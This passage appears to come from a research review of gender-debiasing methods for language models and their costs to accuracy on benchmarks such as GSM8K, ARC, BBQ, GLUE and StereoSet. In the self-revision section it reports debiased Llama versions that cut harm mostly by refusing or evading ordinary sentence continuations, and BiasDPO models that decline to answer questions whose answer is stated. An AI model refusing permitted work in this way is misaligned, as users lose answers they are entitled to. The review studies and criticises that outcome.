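| | Qwen3-4B | 24.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 22.1 | 0.8 |

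With both preference-training methods, accuracy on GSM8K fell least on every model. This may be because the tests are scored differently. On GSM8K, the model writes out a solution and the software checks the final number. On ARC-Challenge and PIQA, the model writes nothing, and the software selects the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, after adjusting for length. Preference training changes the probabilities of whole answers, so it could change which answer is selected without removing the knowledge needed to choose correctly. Having the models write out their ARC answers would test this explanation.

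BiasEdit's results are harder to explain. The edited Qwen model scored 30.7% on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing gives about 25%, but still solved 74.5% of the math problems. The edited Llama model kept nearly all of its ARC score but lost 22 points in math. Testing Llama only on multiple-choice questions would have missed most of its loss in accuracy.

### Which losses are larger than chance

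Lan and colleagues do not give the sizes of their test sets, but the usual ones have 1,172 questions for ARC-Challenge, 1,319 for GSM8K and 1,838 for PIQA. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two models' averages would be 1.8 to 2.0 points if they had answered separate sets of these sizes. The real margin is smaller because both models answered the same questions. It would be about 1 point if debiasing changed one answer in ten from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

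Seven of the 18 differences exceed even the wider margin: the three for GenderAlign, the three for BiasEdit, and the one for BiasDPO on Llama. BiasDPO's average loss on Qwen falls just within that margin, but only because a gain in math offset a 5.9-point loss on ARC-Challenge. That loss is too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

Nine of the other differences are 0.3 points or less. Each could easily be chance, but is also compatible with a real loss of about a point. Averaging over the three models gives a more precise estimate of the loss, 0.01 points for SynDebias and 0.04 for DSO. The margin of error is roughly half a point if debiasing changed one answer in ten, or one point if the calculation ignores that the original and debiased models answered the same questions.

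Lan and colleagues report no repeated runs or standard deviations, so it is unclear how much these margins would change if the models were trained again. Ordinary variation between seeds is unlikely to explain losses of 8 to 15 points, but a failed run or poorly chosen settings might. BiasEdit did badly on all three models, so a single failed run is unlikely to explain its losses, but poorly chosen settings still could.

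### Low cost with little debiasing

A method can preserve accuracy by barely changing the model, so the table compares the average drop in accuracy on Llama with three other scores. The ideal is 50 for CrowS-Pairs and the StereoSet stereotype score, and 100 for the language modeling score.

| Method | Accuracy cost | CrowS-Pairs | Stereotype score | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
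| Original | | 63.44 | 70.68 | 93.98 |
| DSO | −0.05 | 63.44 | 70.68 | 93.98 |
| SynDebias | −0.04 | 64.69 | 74.35 | 93.32 |
| Acmite | 1.25 | 59.38 | 68.06 | 93.98 |
| GenderAlign | 7.60 | 61.56 | 71.73 | 92.93 |
| BiasDPO | 8.03 | 62.81 | 70.16 | 93.98 |
| BiasEdit | 8.35 | 61.25 | 68.59 | 71.47 |

DSO left all three of the other scores unchanged, and SynDebias made both bias scores slightly worse. Their small accuracy losses on Llama are therefore weak evidence that debiasing does not reduce accuracy. BiasDPO reduced accuracy by 8 points but improved each bias score by less than one point, so a large loss of accuracy does not imply a large reduction in bias.

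Acmite improved both bias scores the most, but only slightly. Nearly all the CrowS-Pairs scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the test has 320 pairs of sentences. Acmite's improvement of 4 points would then correspond to 13 pairs.

DSO might have reduced bias more at a higher strength, but accuracy might then have fallen. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report bias and two measures of performance at several strengths. For one model, raising the strength from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the bias in the model's choices for each occupation from 30.5% to 17.5%. One performance measure fell from 90.3% to 69.0%, while the other barely changed. For another model, raising the strength from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered neither performance measure, so the strength that preserves performance has to be found separately for each model.

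### Accuracy on BBQ

Lan and colleagues also report accuracy on the gender questions in BBQ. Each cell of the table gives accuracy first on open questions, where the model should decline to guess, and then on questions whose text states the answer.

| Method | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 / 89.4 | 91.5 / 86.6 | 75.0 / 81.2 |
| DSO | 90.1 / 89.9 | 90.7 / 86.7 | 73.5 / 81.1 |
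| SynDebias | 87.1 / 89.3 | 90.9 / 86.5 | 72.8 / 81.8 |
| Acmite | 89.5 / 90.1 | 91.7 / 86.8 | 77.0 / 82.6 |
| GenderAlign | 87.2 / 62.1 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 35.2 / 39.3 |
| BiasDPO | 95.7 / 86.9 | 94.1 / 83.5 | 80.3 / 81.0 |
| BiasEdit | 67.0 / 74.4 | 91.6 / 86.1 | 76.4 / 82.3 |

GenderAlign reduced accuracy the most. On BBQ questions where the text stated the answer, Llama's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 39.3%. On questions where the text left the answer open, it fell to 35.2%. Excessive caution cannot explain these results, because a model that always declined to answer would get every open question right. Each question has three options, so both scores are close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The model's bias scores were still close to the ideal of zero, at −1.8 and −3.8, as they would be if it were guessing at random.

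BiasDPO made two of the models, Phi-4-mini and Qwen, more cautious. They got better at questions whose text leaves the answer open and about 3 points worse at questions whose text states it. This fits the training data, in which the preferred answers are like the one that leaves the nurse's gender open. A model trained on many such examples may decline to answer even when the text states the answer.

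BBQ can't replace general tests because it can miss losses in other abilities. BiasEdit slightly raised Llama's accuracy on both kinds of BBQ question, even though the same model lost 22 points in math.

### Selective activation

Acmite trains its adapter to give nearly the same response whether or not a stereotype is in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model, first extracts 3,953 stereotypes from two existing datasets and writes a fair counterpart to each. The training objective is

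L = L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃

L₁ rewards the model for reproducing a neutral response to an ordinary prompt. L₂ penalises it if adding a stereotype to the prompt changes its next-word probabilities, and L₃ penalises it if the stereotype and its fair counterpart lead to different probabilities. The weights λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each penalty counts.

When someone uses the finished model, a separate program decides whether to switch the adapter on:

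1. A small embedding model turns the input into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The program compares this vector with the vectors of the stored stereotypes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
3. If the highest similarity is at least 0.60, the program switches the adapter on. Otherwise the original model answers alone.

Lan and colleagues tested the adapter on Phi-4-mini with and without this rule.

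| Adapter | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (original model) | 61.26 | 80.89 | 77.15 | 73.10 |
| Always on | 57.51 | 77.71 | 69.21 | 68.14 |
| On for relevant inputs | 61.60 | 81.20 | 76.93 | 73.24 |

The adapter lowers accuracy by about 5 points when it is always on, a larger drop than GenderAlign caused on the same model. The rule avoids this loss by keeping the adapter off for more than 99% of the ARC-Challenge and GSM8K questions and about 91% of the PIQA questions. The scores in the last row therefore come mostly from the original model.

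Loosening the threshold to 0.55 turned the adapter on for 23% of the PIQA questions and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. If all of that loss came from the questions with the adapter on, accuracy on those questions fell by about 8 points, the same as when the adapter was always on. The rule thus limits how many questions the adapter affects, but does not reduce the accuracy loss on those questions.

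This trade-off may still be worthwhile for a developer. The remaining risk is to inputs about gender, because the adapter is most likely to be active on them. On BBQ, Phi-4-mini with Acmite lost 2.8 points on questions where the text left the answer open and gained 0.7 where the text stated it. The other two models improved slightly on both.

Nearly all of Acmite's loss on Llama came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 3.2 points, or about 42 questions. The rule uses the same embedding model and threshold for every language model, so the adapter should have been on for only about 13 GSM8K questions (1%), too few to account for the loss. Some of the loss probably comes from other variation between the two test runs, perhaps in how the model sampled its answers or in the software settings. If so, other differences of a few points on GSM8K in this comparison could have the same cause.

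### What the BiasEdit and BiasDPO papers found

The original BiasEdit paper was much more optimistic than the later comparison. Xu and colleagues write that the method has "little to no impact" on general capabilities. They tested four models on OpenBookQA (science facts), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect).

| Model | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | COPA | Average loss |
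|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8 → 78.9 | 70.0 → 65.2 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.2 → 82.9 | 64.3 → 62.9 | 78.0 → 77.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 46.8 → 46.5 | 62.0 → 61.9 | 62.0 → 61.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 40.4 → 40.6 | 55.0 → 55.4 | 24.8 → 24.7 | −0.2 |

The description fits the two smaller models but not Llama 3, which lost 4.8 points on BoolQ. That drop is well beyond sampling error, since the usual BoolQ test set has more than 3,000 questions. Language modeling scores on the gender part of StereoSet fell further, by 4.8 points for Gemma, 8.8 for GPT-2 and Mistral, and 13.4 for Llama 3.

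The training objective suggests why. BiasEdit trains its editing networks to minimise

KL(S, A) + KL(A, S) + λ KL(M₀, M)

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. S and A are the model's probabilities for the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and M₀ and M are its probabilities for the nonsense sentence with "fish", before and after the edit. The last term protects only the nonsense sentence, and nothing keeps the two sensible sentences probable. An edit can satisfy the objective by making both of them less likely, and the language modeling score then falls because "fish" starts to win.

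Xu and colleagues' testing procedure may also have understated the loss of accuracy. The editing networks computed a separate set of weight changes for each batch of test sentences, and the reported StereoSet scores are averages over these edited models. Releasing a debiased model would require a single set of changes that works for every input.

Later studies found larger losses. Lan and colleagues measured average drops of 8 to 15 points, and the StereoSet stereotype score on Phi-4-mini worsened from 67.5 to 71.2. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested BiasEdit on three models. On Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced bias only with a large loss of reasoning accuracy. However, the edited 70B model had a stereotype score of exactly 0 on StereoSet, which suggests a broken model or a failed test. BiasEdit seems easy to apply badly, and it is unclear how much of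 the damage a careful choice of layers and settings could prevent.

The original BiasDPO paper did not test general knowledge or reasoning, so its results do not contradict the 8-point loss that Lan and colleagues later measured on Llama. Allam trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on about 1,100 pairs of answers and tested it on four benchmarks of bias, toxic language and truthfulness. The closest to a test of general knowledge or reasoning was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and accuracy on it rose from 0.42 to 0.45.

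The settings in Allam's experiment suggest how such a loss could arise. The version that worked best on BBQ minimises

(log R − 1/(2β))²

where R is how many times the odds of the better answer over the worse one have grown since training began. Allam found that small values of β generally reduced bias more, and chose 0.01. The target for log R is then 50, which means multiplying the odds by about 5 × 10²¹. A short training run would probably come nowhere near this, but the objective keeps pushing the model away from its original behaviour for as long as training lasts. A larger β would stop sooner and probably do less damage, at the price of weaker debiasing.

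### Steering and removing attention heads

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of changing a model's internals without retraining it. To make a chosen stereotype easier to trace, they first added an invented word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vectors, so that the model attached the stereotype to it. For example, the model might learn that people from a country with the invented name are always late.

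The steering method averages the difference between the model's activations on unbiased and biased paragraphs, then adds this average to one layer as the model runs. The other method targets attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another. It looks for heads that push the model towards the stereotyped answer, then sets the output of the 30 strongest to zero. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

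| Model | Original | Steering | 30 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Steering caused no visible loss, although rounding could hide a drop of almost a point. Removing heads lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points. Islam and colleagues report an average drop of 3%, which matches the loss as a share of the original scores, and call it negligible. The 5-point loss on the smaller Llama model is too large to call negligible. Losses of 3 and 5 points are also far too large to be sampling error on a test as long as MMLU.

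An attention head usually has more than one function, so removing it can also remove something useful. But the number of heads removed does not determine how much accuracy is lost. In a variant of the method, Islam and colleagues removed 150 heads from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and accuracy fell by at most one point.

These MMLU results come from models debiased for stereotypes about nationality. In a separate experiment that included gender, steering lowered the StereoSet stereotype score of Llama 3 8B from 75.3 to 50.3, and removing attention heads lowered it to 53.2. Islam and colleagues do not report MMLU accuracy for those models, so the effect of the gender debiasing on accuracy is still unknown.

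### Effects on other kinds of bias

Debiasing for gender might also change how a model treats race or religion. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested this by applying four methods to ten models, targeting gender, profession, race and religious bias separately, for a total of 160 experiments, 40 of them on gender. The methods were a debiasing prompt, BiasEdit, and two versions of a projection method, one applied to a single layer near the end of the network and the other to the last five layers.

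Every debiased model was scored on all four categories of StereoSet using ICAT, the benchmark's combined score. ICAT improved significantly in the targeted category in only 20.6% of the experiments. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on untargeted categories, or about 150 of 480. If debiasing had no side effects, only a few percent of those checks would show a significant decline by chance. Some untargeted categories also improved, so the 31.5% does not measure the net effect.

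Averaged over all methods and categories, the language modeling score fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. Chand and colleagues count an item as correct if the model rates either sensible continuation as more probable than the unrelated one. A lower score means the model more often made the serious error of rating the unrelated continuation as more probable than both sensible ones.

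BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score most often, in 72.5% of the experiments that used it, but its results also varied most from model to model. In one experiment where it appeared to succeed, the language modeling score fell by more than 20 points.

The study does not test general knowledge or reasoning. StereoSet also has only 242 items about gender and 78 about religion, so one religion item moves a score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues suggest that these small samples may partly explain why debiasing aimed at other categories affected these two the most.

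### Prompting and self-revision

A debiasing prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it may reduce accuracy less than retraining does. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* tests this by comparing prompts with two kinds of retraining, CDA and a projection method, each stopped once it had reduced bias as much as the prompt. The prompts lowered accuracy less on reading comprehension, logical inference and coreference resolution. They also changed the model's final internal vectors less. The cosine similarity between the original and debiased vectors was 0.73 to 0.87 with prompts and 0.51 to 0.66 with retraining.

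The eight models in that study have only 61 to 256 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Newer studies show that prompts can still harm language modeling. Xu and colleagues found that Self-Debias, a prompt-based method, lowered the language modeling score for gender by 36 to 40 points on Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, whereas Meade and colleagues had found a loss of only 2 points on GPT-2. The larger drop leaves the newer models close to guessing, which may reflect a poor fit between the method and these models.

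Chand and colleagues found that a prompt that began "Please respond without gender stereotypes or bias", or its equivalent for another category, lowered the stereotype score in 45% of cases. At least half of their models were not trained to follow instructions, so this figure probably understates how well such prompts work on modern chat models.

Raj and colleagues adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype. They applied these techniques through prompting, training, or self-revision, in which the model is told to remove any bias from its first answer. The techniques cover nine kinds of bias, including gender.

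Reasoning accuracy on ARC and Balanced COPA, a version of COPA without misleading word patterns, mostly stayed at or above the original level. The exception was a prompt with one worked example, which lowered accuracy on Balanced COPA for two of the three models. Self-revision reduced bias far more than training alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, it moved the CrowS-Pairs score from 65.2 to 45.8, while training moved it only to 64.2.

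Self-revision slows responses because it runs the model twice, and accuracy scores do not measure this delay. The average response time rose from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B and also doubled on the two larger models.

Some versions also stopped giving useful answers. Raj and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue 50 sentences about different groups of people and used GPT-5.5 to score the continuations for harm, refusal and respectful detail. Lower scores are better for harm and refusal, and higher scores are better for respectful detail.

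| Version | Harm (0 to 6) | Refusal or evasion (0 to 2) | Respectful detail (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Training | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Self-revision | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Prompt | 0.08 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Training and self-revision | 0.10 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

The two versions that nearly eliminated harm did so mostly by refusing or evading the task, which makes the model less useful. Multiple-choice tests cannot detect this loss because the model has to pick one of the options. The refusals also depend on the test, since the same prompt caused none in a second set of open-ended sentences.

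Training settings also affect accuracy. Raj and colleagues trained adapters with five combinations of size and scaling, keeping the data and random seed the same. Average reasoning accuracy varied by 1.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.0 on Qwen3.5 27B and 1.5 on Llama 3.3 70B. A difference of a point or two between debiasing methods may therefore come from the training settings rather than the methods.

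### Costs in deployed models

All of these figures come from researchers who added debiasing to models with downloadable weights. None measures how much accuracy a developer gave up by reducing gender bias in a commercial chat model. *GenderAlign* notes that companies such as Anthropic have made significant progress against gender bias but do not publish the data they use for this training. Without that data, outsiders cannot train a version of the same model that leaves out the gender examples and compare the two.

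Developers could run this comparison themselves by training the model once with the gender examples and once with the same amount of other data instead. Comparing the model before and after all of its safety training would not be enough, because that training also covers matters such as dangerous requests and honesty.

The same problem affects the open models. Lan and colleagues started from versions that had already been through their developers' training, which may have included steps to reduce bias. Their results therefore measure the accuracy lost through further debiasing, because the original models' scores already reflect any accuracy lost in the developers' training.

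## Tests limited to examples that involve gender

If debiasing mainly changes how a model handles gender, most questions on an ordinary test cannot reveal the damage. Suppose 10% of the test examples involve gender, accuracy on them falls by 5 points, and accuracy on the rest stays the same. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points. In general,

overall accuracy cost = g × (cost on gender examples) + (1 − g) × (cost on other examples)

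where g is the share of examples that involve gender. The smaller g is, the more the other examples dilute the loss.

Dilution also makes the loss harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them about gender, and debiasing changes whether the model's answer is right on 10% of questions. With 80% power, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.9 points on the whole test and 2.8 points on the gender questions. A 5-point drop on the gender questions would therefore be detectable, but the resulting 0.5-point drop on the whole test would usually be missed. Limiting the test to the gender questions makes the effect ten times larger but the standard error only about three times larger.

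### GLUE split by gendered words

Kaneko and colleagues looked for this effect in GLUE. They scored BERT-base separately on validation examples with female words such as "she", those with male words such as "he", and those with occupational words such as "nurse". Across the nine tasks, 24% of the examples contain a female word and 11% an occupational one. They tested CDA, extra dropout and context debiasing. Context debiasing is a projection method that fine-tunes the model to remove gender information from its vectors while preserving the rest of their meaning.

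The table shows changes in score, so a negative number means the score fell.

| Task | Examples | With female words | CDA, all | CDA, female | Dropout, all | Dropout, female | Context, all | Context, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 174 | −1.36 | −3.42 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.86 |
| MNLI | 9,832 | 3,467 | −0.55 | −0.90 | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.47 |
| MRPC | 408 | 101 | −0.96 | −1.28 | −0.82 | −1.12 | −0.88 | −1.01 |
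| QNLI | 5,463 | 2,149 | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.01 | −1.11 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 7,415 | −0.21 | −0.69 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| RTE | 277 | 113 | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.01 | −1.24 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 187 | −0.11 | −0.81 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 513 | −1.01 | −1.95 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| WNLI | 71 | 27 | −2.82 | −3.07 | −2.01 | −2.21 | −1.52 | −1.88 |

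In all 27 comparisons, results were worse on examples with female words than on the full set. With CDA, the CoLA score fell by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 on sentences with female words. With dropout, it rose by 0.42 overall but fell by 0.14 on those sentences. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that ordinary evaluations underestimate the effect of debiasing on performance.

Accuracy also fell on examples that don't involve gender. On MNLI, CDA lowered accuracy by about 0.36 points on examples without female words, and these examples account for about 42% of the overall loss.

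Many of the differences also come from only a few answers. The 2.82-point drop on WNLI amounts to two answers out of 71, and the 0.81-point drop on SST-2 reviews with female words amounts to one or two out of 187. On CoLA, Drechsel and Herbold's margin of error for a single model reached 6.3 points on the full validation set. It would be about 2.4 times as wide on 174 sentences, so the gap between 1.36 and 3.42 could easily be due to chance.

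QQP gives firmer evidence because it is so large. With CDA, accuracy fell by 0.69 points on question pairs with female words and by about 0.10 on the other 33,015. Fine-tuning BERT with a new seed changes about 5% of its answers on QQP. If debiasing changed as many, the 0.59-point difference between the two drops would have a standard error of about 0.29. The difference would then be just large enough to be statistically significant, before allowing for variation between training runs or for the 26 other comparisons.

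The paper gives no standard deviations and mentions no repeated runs, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile with the sizes of the subsets. Only six WNLI examples contain an occupational word, so each answer changes accuracy by 16.7 points. The reported drop of 2.71 points with CDA therefore can't come from a single run, though an average over dozens of runs could produce it. On QNLI, context debiasing raised accuracy by 0.25 points overall but lowered it by 0.06 on the 5,371 examples with male words. For both figures to be right, accuracy on the remaining 92 examples must have risen by about 18 points, which is hard to believe on a task where BERT usually scores about 91%.

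The paper also counts a surprisingly high number of examples with male words: 722 in CoLA, 98% of the examples in QNLI and all 71 in WNLI. The male subset is often nearly the whole test, so scores on it cannot isolate the effect of debiasing on gendered text.

A second experiment offers better evidence because it shows a trend across eleven settings, which chance is less likely to produce than a single difference. Kaneko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on QQP, MNLI and QNLI, and swapped the gendered pronouns in a share of the training examples that ranged from none to all in steps of 10%. The loss on examples with female, male or occupational words grew as they swapped more, but the overall loss on QQP and MNLI went up and down.

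They also checked that more swapping reduced bias. They gave the models pairs of sentences such as "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet", where the first neither implies nor contradicts the second. The models classified such pairs correctly more often as the share of swapped examples rose.

The experiment does not show why the loss grows. More swapping weakens stereotypes, but it also adds more faulty sentences like "He gets pregnant", which teach the model false things about gender. Repeating the experiment without the faulty swaps would show how much of the loss they cause.

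### Predicting words whose gender is known

The loss can be much larger when the answer is a gendered word. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) distinguish gender bias, such as the link between "nurse" and "she", from factual gender. Factual gender comes from a word's meaning, as in "queen", or from a pronoun elsewhere in the text. A model should ignore the bias but still use "she" for someone the text has already called "she".

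They tried to remove one without the other:

1. They hid words in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring". Revealing "nurse" changes the model's vector for the hidden pronoun, which reflects bias. Revealing "she" changes its vector for the hidden noun, which reflects factual gender.
2. They rotated the vectors into new coordinates and learned how strongly each coordinate reflects each kind of information.
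3. They removed the coordinates that reflect bias. In a second version, they kept any of these that reflect factual gender more strongly.

They tested two sizes of BERT and a small version of ELECTRA, a related model from 2020. The first measure below is how often the model correctly guesses a hidden word in 2,077 ordinary sentences. The others are its accuracy at guessing hidden pronouns in 8,908 passages from GAP, a coreference dataset. In these passages, a person's name usually reveals the pronoun's gender. All figures are percentages, with the filter applied to the last layer.

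| Model | Version | All words | All pronouns | Male pronouns | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | Original | 51.6 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 78.1 |
| | Bias removed | 51.5 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 62.4 |
| | Bias removed, factual gender kept | 51.5 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.6 |
| BERT base | Original | 52.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| | Bias removed | 47.9 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 53.1 |
| | Bias removed, factual gender kept | 47.9 | 65.9 | 73.4 | 58.4 |
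| ELECTRA | Original | 49.9 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| | Bias removed | 42.9 | 50.6 | 73.1 | 28.0 |
| | Bias removed, factual gender kept | 43.4 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 64.2 |

Debiasing BERT large lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on words in general and by 10.9 points on pronouns. This shows much more clearly than the GLUE results how a general test can dilute a loss on examples that involve gender. The pronoun loss was measured on thousands of passages and is far too large to be sampling error.

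Accuracy also fell mainly on female pronouns. BERT large lost 15.7 points on these and 5.9 on male ones. ELECTRA improved on male pronouns while its accuracy on female ones dropped to 28%, so it had started to favour "he" even when the text indicated a woman.

When the filter kept factual gender information, BERT large regained more than half of the accuracy it had lost on pronouns, and BERT base regained about a quarter. ELECTRA was more accurate than the original model, possibly because stereotypes had caused some of its errors. Keeping this information also weakened the debiasing somewhat. For BERT base, a measure of how far 104 gender-neutral nouns shift the model towards "he" or "she" fell by 63%, compared with 73% when the filter removed all the bias coordinates.

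### DiFair

*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests for both goals with 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word hidden. In 984 of them, the context reveals the gender, so the model should give one gender a much higher probability. In the other 1,522, the context doesn't reveal it, so the model should give both genders similar probabilities.

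For each sentence, the researchers take the absolute difference between the probabilities the model gives to its most likely male word and its most likely female word. The gender-specific score S is the average difference on the first set, as a percentage. The gender-neutral score N is 100 minus the average difference on the second set, also as a percentage. The combined score is 2SN/(S + N), which is zero for a model that always gives the two words equal probability. A human annotator scored 93.9.

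They tested five debiasing methods on BERT-base. One of them, ADELE, trains small add-on modules on gender-swapped text. Another, Auto-Debias, searches for prompts that produce the largest gender differences and trains the model to reduce those differences. A third, orthogonal projection, is the context debiasing method that Kaneko and colleagues used.

| BERT-base | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Combined |
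|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| CDA | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Extra dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| ADELE | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |

CDA, ADELE and Auto-Debias made the model more neutral both in sentences where it should be neutral and in sentences that call for one gender. Auto-Debias nearly eliminated the model's gender preference in the second kind, although its creators had found no harm on GLUE. Extra dropout and orthogonal projection changed little in either kind. Only three of the 15 debiased models in the main comparison had a better combined score than their originals. All three used extra dropout, and the largest gain was 1.6 points.

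However, dropout's effect was inconsistent. On BERT-large, it cut the gender-specific score from 64.8 to 19.7. Zakizadeh and colleagues suggest that randomness in training may be the cause, and Webster and colleagues also had an unstable run when they used extra dropout on a large BERT. Training with several seeds per method would show whether randomness explains the drop.

The gender-specific score is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Because it uses the absolute difference, a model that confidently chose the wrong gender would score as well as one that confidently chose the right gender. CDA's 24-point drop therefore shows that the model became less decisive, but doesn't measure how many more mistakes it made. With CDA, the model's first choice was also a gendered word less often (71.1% of the time, down from 80.0%), so part of the drop may come from the model choosing other kinds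 of words. Counting how often the model preferred the correct gender would measure the loss of accuracy directly.

### Keeping factual gender in Llama models

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) applied the idea of keeping factual gender to Llama models. Its method edits the weights in about nine to twelve of the middle and upper layers. It finds stereotypical information with prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 professions, and finds factual gender with the same prompts, using 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". It then uses LEACE to erase the stereotypical directions, except those where the stereotypical signal is weak compared with the factual one.

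They prove that erasing stereotypes leaves factual gender untouched if the two kinds of information lie in perpendicular directions and are independent once the model's vector is known. They acknowledge that a real model is unlikely to meet these conditions. In Llama 2 13B, the edits erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in each layer, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

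To measure the effect on predictions, they fitted the equation

y = aₛxₛ + a_f x_f + b

to professions that they had not used for debiasing. Here y is the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she", xₛ is how strongly people associate the profession with men, and x_f is how far the word itself denotes a man. Ideally, debiasing would bring aₛ to zero and leave a_f unchanged. The last column below divides a_f by aₛ, so a higher number means that the model relies more on factual gender relative to stereotypes.

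| Model | Version | Stereotype effect aₛ | Factual effect a_f | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.3 |
| | LEACE edit | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.4 |
| | Dual debiasing | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.3 |
| | LEACE edit | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.6 |
| | Dual debiasing | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
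| | LEACE edit | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.9 |
| | Dual debiasing | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.5 |

Dual debiasing preserved more factual gender than the ordinary LEACE edit, but factual gender still lost 36% to 40% of its effect on the models. It also left more of the stereotypes in place. On Llama 3, the ratio of stereotypes removed to factual gender lost was worse than with the ordinary edit, so dual debiasing may partly be a milder edit rather than a more selective one. On WinoBias, however, it reduced bias at least as much as the ordinary edit. For Llama 3, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 36.8 points to 18.7 with dual debiasing and 18.8 with the ordinary edit.

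Limisiewicz and colleagues describe the effect on tasks unrelated to gender as minimal. For Llama 2 7B, dual debiasing lowered MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to 34.0%. That loss is too large to attribute to the choice of questions on a test as long as MMLU. Llama 3 lost 3.6 and 2.0 points on the two parts of ARC, and the researchers think this may be because they edited too many layers.

Debiasing ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2 13B, lowered COMET scores by only 0.1 for translation from Czech into English, but by 0.9 to 1.2 from English into Czech, which marks gender on many more words. The ordinary LEACE edit reduced the effect of stereotypes on Czech translations, but it widened the difference in F1 between male and female professions from 2.1 to 17.7 points. Dual debiasing at its standard setting narrowed that gap only to 14.6. A setting that kept more factual gender information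 narrowed it to 7.2, but allowed stereotypes more influence than the standard setting did. A developer therefore has to choose how much factual gender information to keep for each language.

### Questions where the groups differ

Sometimes the correct answer to a question depends on group membership. US law, for instance, requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each about such differences. The correct answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats the groups the same in the other half.

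Four of the benchmarks ask about facts, such as which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020. The other four ask for value judgments, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful. The researchers use two measures:

- Difference awareness is A/(A + B + C), the share of questions with a real difference that the model answers correctly. A is the number of correct answers, B the number that pick the wrong group, and C the number that deny any difference.
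- Contextual awareness is A/(A + D + E), where D + E is the number of questions without a relevant difference on which the model nevertheless singles out a group.

They gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier studies. One prompt includes the statement that taking protected characteristics into account is illegal. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither women nor men were.

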